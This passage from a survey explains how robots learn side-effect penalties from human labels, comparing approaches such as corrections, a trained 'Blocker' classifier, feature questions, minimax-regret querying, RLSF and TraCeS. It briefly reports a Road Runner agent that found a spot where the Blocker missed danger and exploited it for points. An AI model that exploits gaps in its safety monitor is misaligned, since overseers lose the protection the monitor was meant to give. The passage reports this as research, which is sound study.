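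Corrections require fewer labels, but this may not save any time. At the 2 seconds per judgment assumed earlier, the owner could give 500 approvals in about 17 minutes, well within two hours.

However, the figure of 500 labels is specific to these small problems. If the robot has four moves, the six combinations of pushing and surface make 24 cases, so 500 random labels give about 20 per case. A real home has more kinds of surface and object, and therefore more cases, but an owner who chose the states deliberately could probably use fewer labels per case.

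Saisubramanian and colleagues also found that random questions covered much more of the driving map than the other formats, and they credit this coverage for the good results. But agents that explored a simulator on their own stayed close to their original routes and still learned to avoid most of the damage. Labels far from the robot's usual route may therefore add little, which would help explain why learning from corrections takes so few labels.

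Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the loss of coverage directly in Catcher, a game about catching falling fruit. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the dangerous states and raises few false alarms. With a strict judge, classifiers trained on random states scored 0.99 on states that were not in their training data, while those trained on demonstrations or corrections scored between 0.45 and 0.48. The scores include states the agent may never visit, so a low score does not necessarily mean the agent behaves badly.

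None of the formats can make up for a missing feature. Saisubramanian and colleagues also removed the surface from the box-pushing predictor's inputs, leaving only whether the robot was pushing, and the robot became worse at avoiding damage. Suppose a tenth of pushes go onto the delicate rug and the rest are harmless. Even with exact penalties, the predictor can only learn an average penalty of 1 for every push, which gives the robot no reason to go around the rug.

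### Judging an action in isolation

The simulated people in these experiments know the true penalty of any action, so the results don't reflect the difficulty real people have labelling isolated actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call feedback on random states unrealistic because people would not naturally give feedback that way.

For the kind of harm in these experiments, the correct answer doesn't depend on context, because a push onto the delicate rug does the same damage whatever came before it. But owners asked "Is this acceptable?" may consider more than the damage. One owner may reject the push because it dirties the rug, while another may approve it, assuming that the robot had no other way through. The planner already weighs the damage against the delay, so if the second owner has also done this before answering, the delay counts twice.

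A narrower question, such as "Would this push dirty anything?", avoids the double counting. It works only if whoever writes it already knows what kind of damage to ask about.

A short clip of the preceding steps can help the owner see, for example, that the box has just come in from a muddy garden. But it takes longer to watch, and it may encourage the owner to judge the robot's progress, as the people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues seem to have done. No experiment here measures how many errors each presentation causes. If harm is rare and the questions are chosen at random, even a few errors would matter.

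### Training a classifier to take over the watching

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the labour of constant supervision. Two of them watched learning agents play slowed-down Atari games, frame by frame, and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe". After about four and a half hours, they trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, on their decisions. It then blocked actions in their place for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

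The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent all of these by changing the player's action at the last moment, so the job required attention but little skill at the game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it. After 16 million frames with an earlier Blocker, the Road Runner agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. It learned to get killed there because repeating the first level earned more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the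 average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. An owner with two hours should probably keep some of that time for rechecking labels.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to 4.4 hours. The overseer therefore watched for more than two minutes per catastrophic example, a cost that a count of interventions would hide.

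The labelling effort rises steeply as the agent improves. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe in only about one frame in 100,000. If the researchers had started with such an agent, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts. In the previous section's terms, the entropy of a label falls from 0.053 bits to 0.00018 bits. For the more complex game Montezuma's Revenge, they estimated at least a year of watching. They suggested having agents seek out harm early in training, or calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region.

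They also tried giving the agent a large penalty for each catastrophe instead of blocking it, but the agent kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, they traced this to the agent gradually forgetting what it had learned about a mistake as it stopped making it. This is a problem for agents that keep learning by trial and error. The box-pushing robot plans with a stored penalty function, so it does not need to repeat the damage to retain the penalty.

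Later systems automate more of the overseer's job. According to *UniIntervene++*, methods that learn from human takeovers still generally leave the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and choose the correction. Its system trains an intervention agent alongside the robot to make those two decisions, and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that total oversight work can grow even as takeovers become rarer, because people spend more time on demonstrations, outcome labels, audits and approvals.

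### Labelling many states at once

Another way to save time is Zhang and colleagues' cluster ranking, which used a map showing 2,000 states at once. They also tested it against comparisons of single states, allowing as many comparisons as would fit into the time each round of cluster ranking took.

Cluster ranking produced better behaviour than single comparisons on the simulated arm and the cheetah. On a third task, curling a simulated swimmer into a horseshoe shape, both methods reached the best achievable result. The researchers had expected single comparisons to match or beat cluster ranking given enough time, because grouping misplaces some states, but single comparisons came close without overtaking it. The human times are rough because a person timed only a small number of rounds.

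The mistakes could be more serious for side effects. Suppose a person ranks five groups of twenty states and accidentally puts one of the most harmful states in the best group. The learner derives 80 comparisons from that state, of which 60 are backwards and 20 rank it above states that are equally bad. The map makes such accidents more likely when the harm is hard to see, because it places states together if they look alike or have similar predicted rewards. For example, a push with a muddy box may appear right next to a push with a clean one.

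A ranking also doesn't show which groups are acceptable, or how much delay is worth accepting to avoid the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues tried asking people for a number for each group, but people found that difficult. It would be simpler to have the owner also mark where the harmless groups end in the ranking, as people did with positive words in the study described earlier. The planner would still need severities for the groups beyond that mark.

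In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) later replaced the map with a tree of nested groups, because they found that the map often separated similar behaviours. The person picks two groups from the tree and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. In six simulated robot tasks, this method raised the final reward by 69% compared with judging one pair at a time.

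In a separate test with human experts, the interface yielded 87% more preferences in the same time, though some of them probably overlap. This system groups videos, which can show damage that takes several steps to appear, whereas Zhang and colleagues used single images.

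## Asking about features instead of states

Most state labels in the box-pushing task are redundant. The 225 squares, with and without the box, make 450 states, and four moves in each make 1,800 actions to label. But the penalty depends only on pushing status and surface, which have six combinations. The three without the box are harmless, and so is pushing on plain floor, so an owner can tell the robot where all the damage is by answering one question about each kind of rug.

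The predictor described earlier already provides some of this saving, because it applies a label from one square of rug to all the others. But random state queries may take a while to reach the relevant case. If the hard-wearing rug covers 5% of the floor, the robot is pushing the box on it in only 2.5% of states, so it takes 40 labels on average to get the first one about that rug. At 2 seconds per label, that takes 80 seconds, so a feature question that takes 30 seconds would be quicker.

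A feature label also identifies the reason for an objection. If the owner only rejects a push on the rug beside the window, a learner that considers both features needs more labels to determine whether the rug or the window was the problem. If the owner names the rug, the learner doesn't need those extra labels.

The half minute is a guess. The experiments in this section count questions, answers or demonstrations of a feature, and none compares formats by how much human time they take.

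### Where the saving disappears

Suppose the owner objects to a muddy box on the rug but not to a clean one, and the robot has no feature for mud. The robot will make needless detours with clean boxes if the owner forbids the rug, and ruin the rug with muddy ones if the owner permits it. State labels don't solve this either, but they would conflict with each other, which is a sign that something is missing, while a single answer about a feature gives no such sign.

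Combinations of features cause a similar problem. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, mention a home where interior doors may stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed. If the aim is to keep the cat in, an owner asked about each door separately might approve opening each one, and a robot that combines the two answers would let the cat out. Ten yes/no features make 45 pairs to ask about, or 1,024 cases if any combination might matter. The saving is therefore large only if the features matter separately, or if someone already knows which combinations to ask about.

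A mistaken feature answer also does more harm than a mistaken state label, because the robot applies it to the whole rug. But the owner has time to answer some questions more than once. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, asking three times and taking the majority reduces that chance to 0.7%. Repetition won't help if the owner misunderstands the question the same way each time.

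### Treating unknown features as locked

Zhang, Durfee and Singh use "feature" to mean a part of the state that the robot might change, such as whether a particular carpet is clean or a particular door is open. Their method has five steps.

1. Sort the features. The robot may change free features, such as its own position. It must never change locked ones. The rest are unknown.
2. Treat the unknown features as locked and look for a plan. The planner maximizes task reward without ever entering a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.
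3. Find the relevant features. The planner pretends that the owner permits everything and notes which unknown features the best plan changes. It then locks some of those, plans again, and adds any new features that the new plan changes. It repeats this for every combination that could make a difference.
4. Ask about one or more relevant features, and mark each as free or locked according to the answer.
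5. Plan again. If there is still no safe plan, ask another question or, if the answers have ruled out every plan, tell the owner that the task can't be done safely.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch across an office with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The fastest plan crosses the carpet. If the carpet is locked, the best plan moves a box and opens a door. If that box is locked too, the best plan moves a different one. No best plan touches the third box or the exterior door, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

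A locked feature works like an unlimited penalty and a free one like a penalty of zero, with no penalties in between. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that the robot stops when some damage is unavoidable, even if the owner would accept a little dirt to get the box moved. The owner could mark the hard-wearing rug as free, but the robot would then cross it to save a single step, just as it did with lenient approval.

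### Choosing which features to ask about

In the 2018 version, the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the owner once to look for a better one. Suppose its safe route takes 20 minutes, and the owner will answer one message asking about two features. Crossing the hard-wearing rug would cut the trip to 11 minutes. Crossing the delicate rug would cut it to 12, or to 10 if the robot could also open a door.

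The regret of a message is the time the robot loses by sending it instead of the best alternative. This loss depends on what the owner would permit, which the robot doesn't know, so it sends the message with the smallest worst-case regret. This rule is called minimax regret.

| Features in the message | Worst case: the owner would permit only | Robot's time | Time after the best message | Regret |
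|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicate rug, door | The hard-wearing rug | 20 min | 11 min | 9 min |
| Hard-wearing rug, door | The delicate rug and the door | 20 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Both rugs | The delicate rug and the door | 12 min | 10 min | 2 min |

A greedy robot would ask about the delicate rug and the door, because the fastest route needs both. A robot using minimax regret would ask about the two rugs, which leaves it at most 2 minutes worse off. This method doesn't require an estimate of how likely the owner is to agree, but without one the robot may guard against a very improbable case.

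Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested their method for choosing questions on 1,500 random 6-by-6 floors with ten carpets each. Its advantage over a greedy rule and random questions was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all the unknown carpets, every method produced good questions. They scored questions by regret, so the experiment does not measure how much work an owner would save.

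*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without any safe plan and asks about one feature at a time. Suppose the robot must open a door and then cross one of two rugs. It assigns a 50% probability to the owner permitting it to open the door, and 60% for each rug.

The robot can stop asking questions once the owner has permitted the door and at least one rug, which gives it a safe plan, or has refused the door or both rugs, which rules out every safe plan. Reaching either result is a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to pick items until every set on a list contains at least one of them. To find a safe plan, the robot needs the owner to permit at least one item in each of the sets {door} and {first rug, second rug}. To rule out every safe plan, it needs the owner to refuse at least one item on each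 of the routes {door, first rug} and {door, second rug}.

The robot scores each possible question by its expected progress on both lists:

$$h = p\,\frac{b}{B} + (1-p)\,\frac{r}{R}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the owner permits the feature. The feature appears in $b$ of the $B$ sets that still need a permission and in $r$ of the $R$ routes that still need a refusal. The door scores $0.5 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \frac{2}{2} = 0.75$, and each rug scores $0.6 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0.4 \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.5$. The robot therefore asks about the door first.

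Half the time, the owner refuses the first request and the robot has no more questions to ask. Otherwise, it asks about one rug and, if the owner refuses, about the other. This takes 1.7 questions on average. A rule that picks the route most likely to be permitted, then asks first for the permission on it most likely to be granted, would start with a rug and average 2.24 questions.

The score can also produce a poor order. If the chance of permission is 90% for the door but only 10% for each rug, the score still puts the door first, which takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the rugs takes 2.09, because the owner will probably refuse both, which shows that no safe plan exists. A second rule in the same paper finds the rugs-first order by accounting for the probability that any safe plan exists, which is only 17% here.

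In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, the robot needed only a few questions on average, and both rules did nearly as well as the best possible order. Computing the best order for 14 carpets took 41 seconds per question. With 40 carpets on a 10 by 10 floor, the robot averaged no more than about nine questions. The simulations treated each carpet as a separate feature, so a robot that knew all carpets of one kind have the same status could ask even fewer.

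### Asking about forbidden states

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) return to questions about single states but ask very few of them. The robot starts from the reward the user gave it and a model of what the user believes about the world. The user can't have meant to forbid a state that lies on a plan they would consider optimal. A state could be forbidden if no such plan visits it, and could be a goal if every such plan does.

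The robot then looks for a plan in its own, more accurate model. In one test, it can use a moving walkway that the user doesn't know about. If it can't reach all the possible goals while avoiding all the possibly forbidden states, it asks about the goals or states that prevent such a plan ("Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?").

Across five kinds of grid world, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 on a 5 by 5 grid to 14.25 on an 11 by 11 grid. Simulated users answered from the true list of forbidden and goal states. The slowest case took under four minutes to compute. Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran the 2018 minimax-regret method with every feature unknown. It solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because the number of plans it must consider can grow exponentially.

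That failure concerns computing time and does not show that feature questions are more work for the user. In the test with 40 carpets, Zhang, Durfee and Singh had already stopped the search for plans after five seconds and chosen questions from the plans found by then.

Feature answers also stay useful for longer than forbidden-state answers. A forbidden-state answer concerns one square on the way to one goal, so a robot with a different errand tomorrow may have to ask about other squares of the same rug. For a single errand, a handful of state questions may take less effort, but a robot that will push boxes around the house all year gets more from a feature answer.

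Mechergui and Sreedharan guarantee that the final plan never violates the user's expectations if the robot's model of the user's beliefs is correct. If that model wrongly includes an expectation that the robot would cross the rug, the robot will remove the rug from the list and never ask the user about it.

### Asking why one run is better

A comparison between two runs is easier to answer than a feature question, but it doesn't show why the owner prefers one run. An owner who prefers the run around the rug may do so because it avoids the rug or because it stays further from the baby's cot.

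Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, simply ask for the reason as well. People watched two simulated car trajectories, said which they preferred, and picked the feature most responsible for their preference. The seven features included speed, distance to other cars and distance to the edge of the road. The learner assumes that the person is likely to name the feature $f$ whose weight $\theta_f$, multiplied by the difference between the two trajectories on that feature, is largest:

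$$P(f) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|\right)$$

$\Phi_f$ is the total of feature $f$ over a trajectory, and $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose. A plain comparison can provide at most 1 bit, while a choice among seven features can add at most 2.8 more bits.

Ten students each answered 20 questions of each type. The learner built one reward from each set of answers, and the students then compared the resulting driving in ten new situations. They chose the trajectory learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

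However, each of those 20 questions had two parts, so the students gave up to twice as many answers. Basu and colleagues matched the number of questions but not the time. If the feature part doubles the time per question, a fair test would set the 20 questions against 40 plain comparisons, which they didn't test on people.

Asking for a reason may also improve the comparison itself. In a pilot study with a few people, the estimated reliability $\beta$ of their comparisons was 1.6 without feature questions and 5.65 with them. If two trajectories' rewards differ by 0.5, a person would choose the better one 69% of the time without feature questions and 94% of the time with them. Part of this increase may be due to the choice of pairs. The algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features so that people could answer the feature question, and such pairs are easier to compare anyway.

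Basu and colleagues also let simulated people say "I don't know" when several features mattered about equally. For one test reward, the learner then assigned a probability of about 0.8 to nearly correct weights, up from 0.6 without the option. When the algorithm anticipated such answers while choosing its questions, this probability fell to 0.23. It seems better to offer the option without planning for it, at least with their method of choosing questions.

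For side effects, the list should probably include "something else". Otherwise an owner worried about mud has to choose one of the seven listed features, and the learner gives that feature too much weight.

### Setting one weight at a time

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer sets the size of a penalty, which neither a permission nor a reason gives directly. Each query leaves one or a few feature weights open and fixes the others. The designer chooses values for the open weights, for instance with a slider, by looking at the behaviour they would produce.

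Fixing some of the weights can reveal preferences that normal behaviour hides. In the paper's example, Alice wants an assistant to book cheap flights, and she dislikes both stopovers and night flights. Her first reward penalizes only price, and the assistant picks the wrong flight. When she adds a penalty for stopovers, it picks the right one, so she doesn't notice that she hasn't penalized night flights. If a query sets the weight on stopovers to zero, Alice has to choose between a $6 night flight and an $8 daytime one, and her choice reveals the missing preference. A designer could similarly discover a missing rug penalty by making the robot indifferent to whatever currently keeps it off the rug.

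The algorithm chooses the open features and the fixed weights to maximize information gain. In the experiments, it had to identify the right reward among a million candidates, which takes about 20 bits. When only one weight was open, the algorithm considered nine possible settings, so each answer could provide at most 3.2 bits and even a perfect designer would need to give at least seven answers.

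After 20 queries, the learned rewards worked better in new environments than rewards learned from randomly chosen queries or from a designer who picks one complete reward. Letting the designer set just one weight per query was enough for good results. A simulated designer answered every query, and real people may find it hard to judge a weight by watching behaviour.

The method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. If the robot trains in a house without vases, it can't learn from the sliders how much the owner cares about vases.

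Demonstrations that reveal nothing about a feature are ambiguous in the same way. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the person may consider the feature unimportant or may not have been attending to it. The paper's robot explains in words what it has inferred, so that the person can give further demonstrations to fill the gap. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead targets such features with preference questions. Both methods still need a list of candidate features to check.

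### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

If the right feature isn't on the list, someone has to add it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this without programming. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. If none of the robot's features explains the push well, the robot asks the person to teach it a new one.

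The person does this with feature traces. For each trace, they move the arm from directly above the laptop, where the feature is strong, to a place where it has faded, such as a comfortable distance away. They don't have to give any numbers. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, an extended version of the paper, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain that numerical labels would take too much effort and that people are unreliable at giving them.

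A small neural network then learns to compute the feature, taking in the positions of the robot's joints and the objects and giving a value from 0 to 1. Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, provides 741 comparisons. The starting points should also have about the same value across traces, and so should the end points. Ten such traces give 7,500 training pairs in total, although most are redundant.

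The robot learns from the traces how to measure distance from the laptop, but not how much that distance matters. To learn that, it returns to the original push and adjusts the new feature's weight until its plans account for the correction.

With ten expert traces per feature, the network learned most of six test features well, such as distance from a table and keeping a cup upright. It had more trouble with a feature that involved two objects at once. The learned rewards were more accurate than those of a network trained on demonstrations of the whole task, even though the demonstrations contained more data. But the researchers had to restrict the input to either positions or orientations, because the network picked up accidental correlations when it had both. Someone who knows what the feature is about may therefore still have to help choose the input.

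Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator. After ten practice traces, they gave ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones, and the difference from the experts was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss one. Rewards built from their features were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the participants were told which features to teach. In the 2022 paper, where the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features.

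Traces suit harms that fade gradually, such as getting too close to a laptop. Whether a robot is over a rug changes abruptly at the rug's edge, and Bobu and colleagues warn that people may find such features cumbersome to teach. The person also has to start each trace in a bad state, which could mean holding coffee over the laptop they want to protect. Using a virtual robot or an empty cup would avoid the risk of a spill.

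Moving the arm can also leave it unclear which object matters. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested this in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, using a laptop with a harmless cup beside it. None of their models learned from arm movements alone that only the laptop mattered. They then moved the laptop while keeping the arm's motion fixed, so only the laptop could explain the difference. With this change, one of their new models learned roughly the right feature, but the original method of Bobu and colleagues did not.

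In another of their tests, the arm was supposed to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The original method had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Ngui and colleagues added that input, along with traces over which the person has no preference. Two models that represent the scene as a network of objects then made almost no error with closed cups. The researchers supplied all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether other people find it natural to correct a scene instead of a robot.

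Telling the robot what is wrong may be easier. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model edits the robot's list of features. The model can add the laptop, widen "laptop" to all electronics and remove features that no longer matter. It also writes the code that computes each new feature, and the robot learns the weights from demonstrations.

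The paper's tests suggest that adding features isn't enough. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (perfect), an earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00 in a grid world when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

Widening a feature from "laptop" to "electronics" means guessing what the person meant. Someone who worries about a laptop may not mind coffee near an old calculator, in which case the robot would take needless detours around the calculator. The robot could find out by asking one more feature question ("All electronics, or just the laptop?").

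## Judging whole trajectories and recovering a penalty for each step

Feature questions work only if somebody can name the feature. An owner who comes home to a dirty rug can reject the robot's run without knowing which pushes dirtied it. The learner then has to infer which steps were responsible, because the planner needs a penalty for each step.

Low and colleagues train a neural network to sort whole runs into categories such as "mild" and "severe". They then consider a crude update that makes every action in a run less likely if the network predicts harm, and more likely if it doesn't. If only one of fifty steps went onto the rug, this update discourages all fifty. The errors partly cancel over many runs because harmless actions also occur in good runs, but the updates are still noisy, and the network's mistakes add to the noise. A version that links the network to a model of the environment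 worked significantly better.

Comparing runs can help identify which step led the owner to reject a run. Suppose ten runs all start on the square by the door. The owner rejects the six that cross the delicate rug and accepts the four that go around it. The square by the door can't be the cause, since the four accepted runs started there too. The rug is the likely cause, because the owner rejected every run that crossed it.

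### Copying the verdict to every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which learns a cost function from an evaluator's judgments of an agent's runs. The method repeats two stages. First, the agent acts, and the evaluator judges some of its runs segment by segment, where a segment can be the whole run. Then the learner updates the cost function from these judgments, and the agent updates its policy.

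The evaluator must label a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expect evaluators to be less consistent when counting unsafe states or going by their overall impression. The method treats every action in every state as either safe or unsafe, so it can't distinguish the delicate rug from the hard-wearing one.

If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is safe, the rule gives

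$$P(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_t p_t$$

We can then choose the estimates that make the evaluator's verdicts most probable. For the ten runs, the formula predicts every verdict if we estimate that the square by the door is safe with probability 1 and the rug with probability 0.

The calculation breaks down when segments are long. A new classifier that gives each step a 50% chance of being safe gives a 500-step run a chance of about one in $10^{150}$. If the evaluator rejects the run, the classifier has already predicted this with near certainty, so it has almost nothing to correct. In mathematical terms, writing $P$ for the product, the gradient of the loss for a rejected segment with respect to $p_t$ has size

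$$\frac{P}{p_t(1-P)}$$

This is almost zero when $P$ is tiny, and it grows without limit as $P$ approaches 1. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on whole runs this way, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

Their solution is to replace $1-\prod_t p_t$, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with $\prod_t (1-p_t)$, the probability that every step is unsafe. The learner then copies the segment's verdict to each step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps, some of which now have the wrong label. The ideal classifier for this task estimates the safety of a step as

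$$p^* = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}$$

where $d_g$ is how often the step occurs in accepted segments and $d_b$ how often it occurs in rejected ones. The learner penalizes any step with an estimate below one half. With each of the ten runs as one segment, the results are as follows.

| Step | Accepted runs | Rejected runs | Safety estimate | Penalized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the square by the door | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | Yes, wrongly |
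| Pushing onto the delicate rug | 0 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Pushing along the route around the rug | 4 | 0 | 1 | No |

The copying rule penalizes the square by the door because it doesn't account for how one bad step is enough to explain a rejection. The exact likelihood would not have penalized that square. Every run starts there, so the copying rule's estimate for the square is the share of runs that the owner accepts. Whenever the owner rejects more than half of the runs, the learner penalizes everything the runs have in common.

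Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer with more data, but the robot has to behave differently in the new runs. More runs of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. Three more acceptable runs would raise the estimate to 7/13, or 0.54, and the penalty would disappear.

### Why the agent becomes too cautious

The penalty can prevent those runs. If the learner wrongly penalizes a corridor because early runs through it often ended on the rug, the robot will avoid the corridor and never collect the verdicts that would remove the penalty. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because a robot with no penalty for crossing a rug will cross it and have the run rejected. The lasting errors are therefore mostly overcautious. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this feedback loop and forgetting together made their agent overly conservative when they kept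 only about the last two rounds of feedback.

The bias has one benefit. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe step never occurs in an accepted segment, so its estimate is 0 and the learner always penalizes it. The learned cost of a policy is therefore at least its true cost, so a policy that stays within the limit on learned cost also stays within the limit on true cost. Occasional oversights don't necessarily remove the penalty. If the owner misses the mud in one of ten runs across the rug, the estimate is 0.1 and the learner still penalizes the step.

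This guarantee assumes that the feedback covers every state. For a state that appears in no labelled segment, the formula gives 0/0, and the neural network's output could be anything. A robot that takes a new route to avoid one rug may well encounter a kind of rug that nobody has judged. The proof also applies only to the ideal classifier, which a trained network approximates.

### How well RLSF worked in simulation

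Chirra and colleagues tested the method on eleven simulated control tasks and three driving tasks. A script with access to the true penalties produced all the labels. It labeled whole runs of 500 or 1,000 steps in seven of the control tasks and single steps in the rest, where longer segments would have made it too hard to tell which steps were at fault.

In Point Circle, a simple robot earns reward for circling but must stay between two boundaries. The table compares RLSF with an agent given the true penalties and with two methods that imitate runs labelled good and avoid those labelled bad.

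| Agent in Point Circle | Return | Steps outside the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Known costs, best run | 45.26 | 0.4% |
| RLSF, average of six runs | 36.42 | 1.9% |
| Imitation, with reward and safety kept separate | 36.20 | 11.4% |
| Imitation, with reward and safety combined | 22.26 | 35.2% |

RLSF earned about 80% of the known-cost agent's return, though this comparison is a little harsh on RLSF because it sets RLSF's average against the other agent's best run. RLSF used about 890 verdicts, whereas the imitation methods received one for every run, or roughly 10,000. The task allowed no violations, and RLSF committed some, so the guarantee did not hold exactly for the trained network. The known-cost agent also missed the limit, so some of RLSF's violations probably come from the policy training and not from the learned costs.

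The excess caution is easier to see in Car Circle, the same task with a car. RLSF left the permitted area less often than the known-cost agent (0.54% of steps against 0.84%) but earned only 65% of that agent's return. Raising the cost limit to compensate for the bias improved the results, but the guarantee still holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, which nobody knows in advance.

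Labels collected for one robot may still be useful for training its replacement. The cost function learned in Point Circle used no inputs about the robot's own body, and the researchers used it to train a four-legged robot without any new labels. This robot earned a return of 2.00, compared with 2.69 when trained with the true costs, and broke the limit less often.

Collecting the labels would be a problem for the owner. At 25 seconds per verdict, 890 verdicts take more than six hours. That time per verdict was assumed earlier for a 50-step run, and the Point Circle runs were ten times as long.

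### Estimating when a run became unacceptable

*TraCeS* returns to the exact likelihood and gives the learner a memory. A recurrent network reads the run one step at a time and updates a summary of what has happened so far. From this it estimates $q_t$, the probability that the run is still acceptable after step $t$. Each step contributes a factor

$$f_t = \frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}, \qquad q_0 = 1$$

and the product of all the factors is $q_T$, the probability that the whole run of $T$ steps is acceptable. The cost of a step is

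$$c_t = -\ln f_t$$

so the costs of all the steps add up to $-\ln q_T$. A step that leaves the probability unchanged costs nothing, and a step that sharply reduces it costs a lot.

This handles cumulative harm, which a fixed penalty per square could not handle. For example, an owner might tolerate up to five dirty squares of rug but reject a run that dirties six. A well-trained network might produce the following values, which are invented for illustration.

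| Push onto a clean square of rug | Probability that the run is still acceptable | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four, taken together | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Fifth | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Sixth | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| Seventh | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Eighth | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0 |

The penalty for the sixth push is more than fifty times the penalty for the fifth, although the two squares may look identical. The robot can use this difference only if its policy takes into account how much damage it has already done, so the researchers feed the network's summary into the policy as well.

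*TraCeS* trains on a product of many factors, a feature that caused trouble for RLSF. It adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities and keeps every $\ln f_t$ at or above −7. In most of the experiments, it also receives verdicts at regular checkpoints during a run, which keeps many of the products short.

Unlike RLSF, this method doesn't require the owner to specify a cost limit, but the owner does choose what share of runs should be acceptable. For a share of 90%, the agent has to keep its average total cost below $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. This is stricter than the owner asked for. Suppose the network gives 95% of runs a probability of 1 of being acceptable and the other 5% a probability of 0.05. The expected share of acceptable runs is just over 95%, but the average cost is 0.15, so the agent still has to become more careful.

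### Damage that the robot can undo

*TraCeS* assumes that once a run has become unacceptable, nothing later can make it acceptable again. This assumption suits a broken vase or a growing number of dirty squares, but not a door that the robot opens and later closes. If the owner objects to open doors, the verdict should return to acceptable when the robot closes the door, but the estimated probability can't rise again because the factors can't exceed 1.

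Harms that depend on a proportion can also break the assumption. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' tasks, a car does mild harm if it drives fast through puddles for more than 25% of its route. A car that does so on two of its first four moves is over the limit after the fourth move. If it drives normally for the next sixteen moves, it ends at 10%, within the limit. The owner can avoid the contradiction by judging only finished runs, but then learns less about when the harm occurred.

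### Counting the verdicts

The researchers tested *TraCeS* on twelve simulated tasks. In four, a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In another four, it has to circle within boundaries, and in the last four, it has to run down an avenue without leaving it. A script again labeled the runs, marking each one acceptable if its total true cost was at most 25.

*TraCeS* kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all twelve tasks. A simpler method that estimates a cost for each step and an overall limit from the same kind of labels exceeded 25 on seven. RLSF, which was compatible with eight of the tasks, exceeded 25 on one, even though it was given the limit. In the easier of two Point Circle tasks, *TraCeS* used more of the permitted cost than RLSF (16.2 compared with 1.6) and earned a higher reward (43.2 compared with 41.9). RLSF earned a higher reward than *TraCeS* on two of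 the speed-limit tasks.

These averages don't show how many runs the owner would accept. The average cost in one avenue task was 24.7, so a substantial share of its runs may have been over the limit.

*TraCeS* used an average of 5,830 labelled trajectories in the easier Point Circle task, but each trajectory has 25 verdicts, one for every 20 of its 500 steps. That makes about 146,000 verdicts, which would take 81 hours at 2 seconds each.

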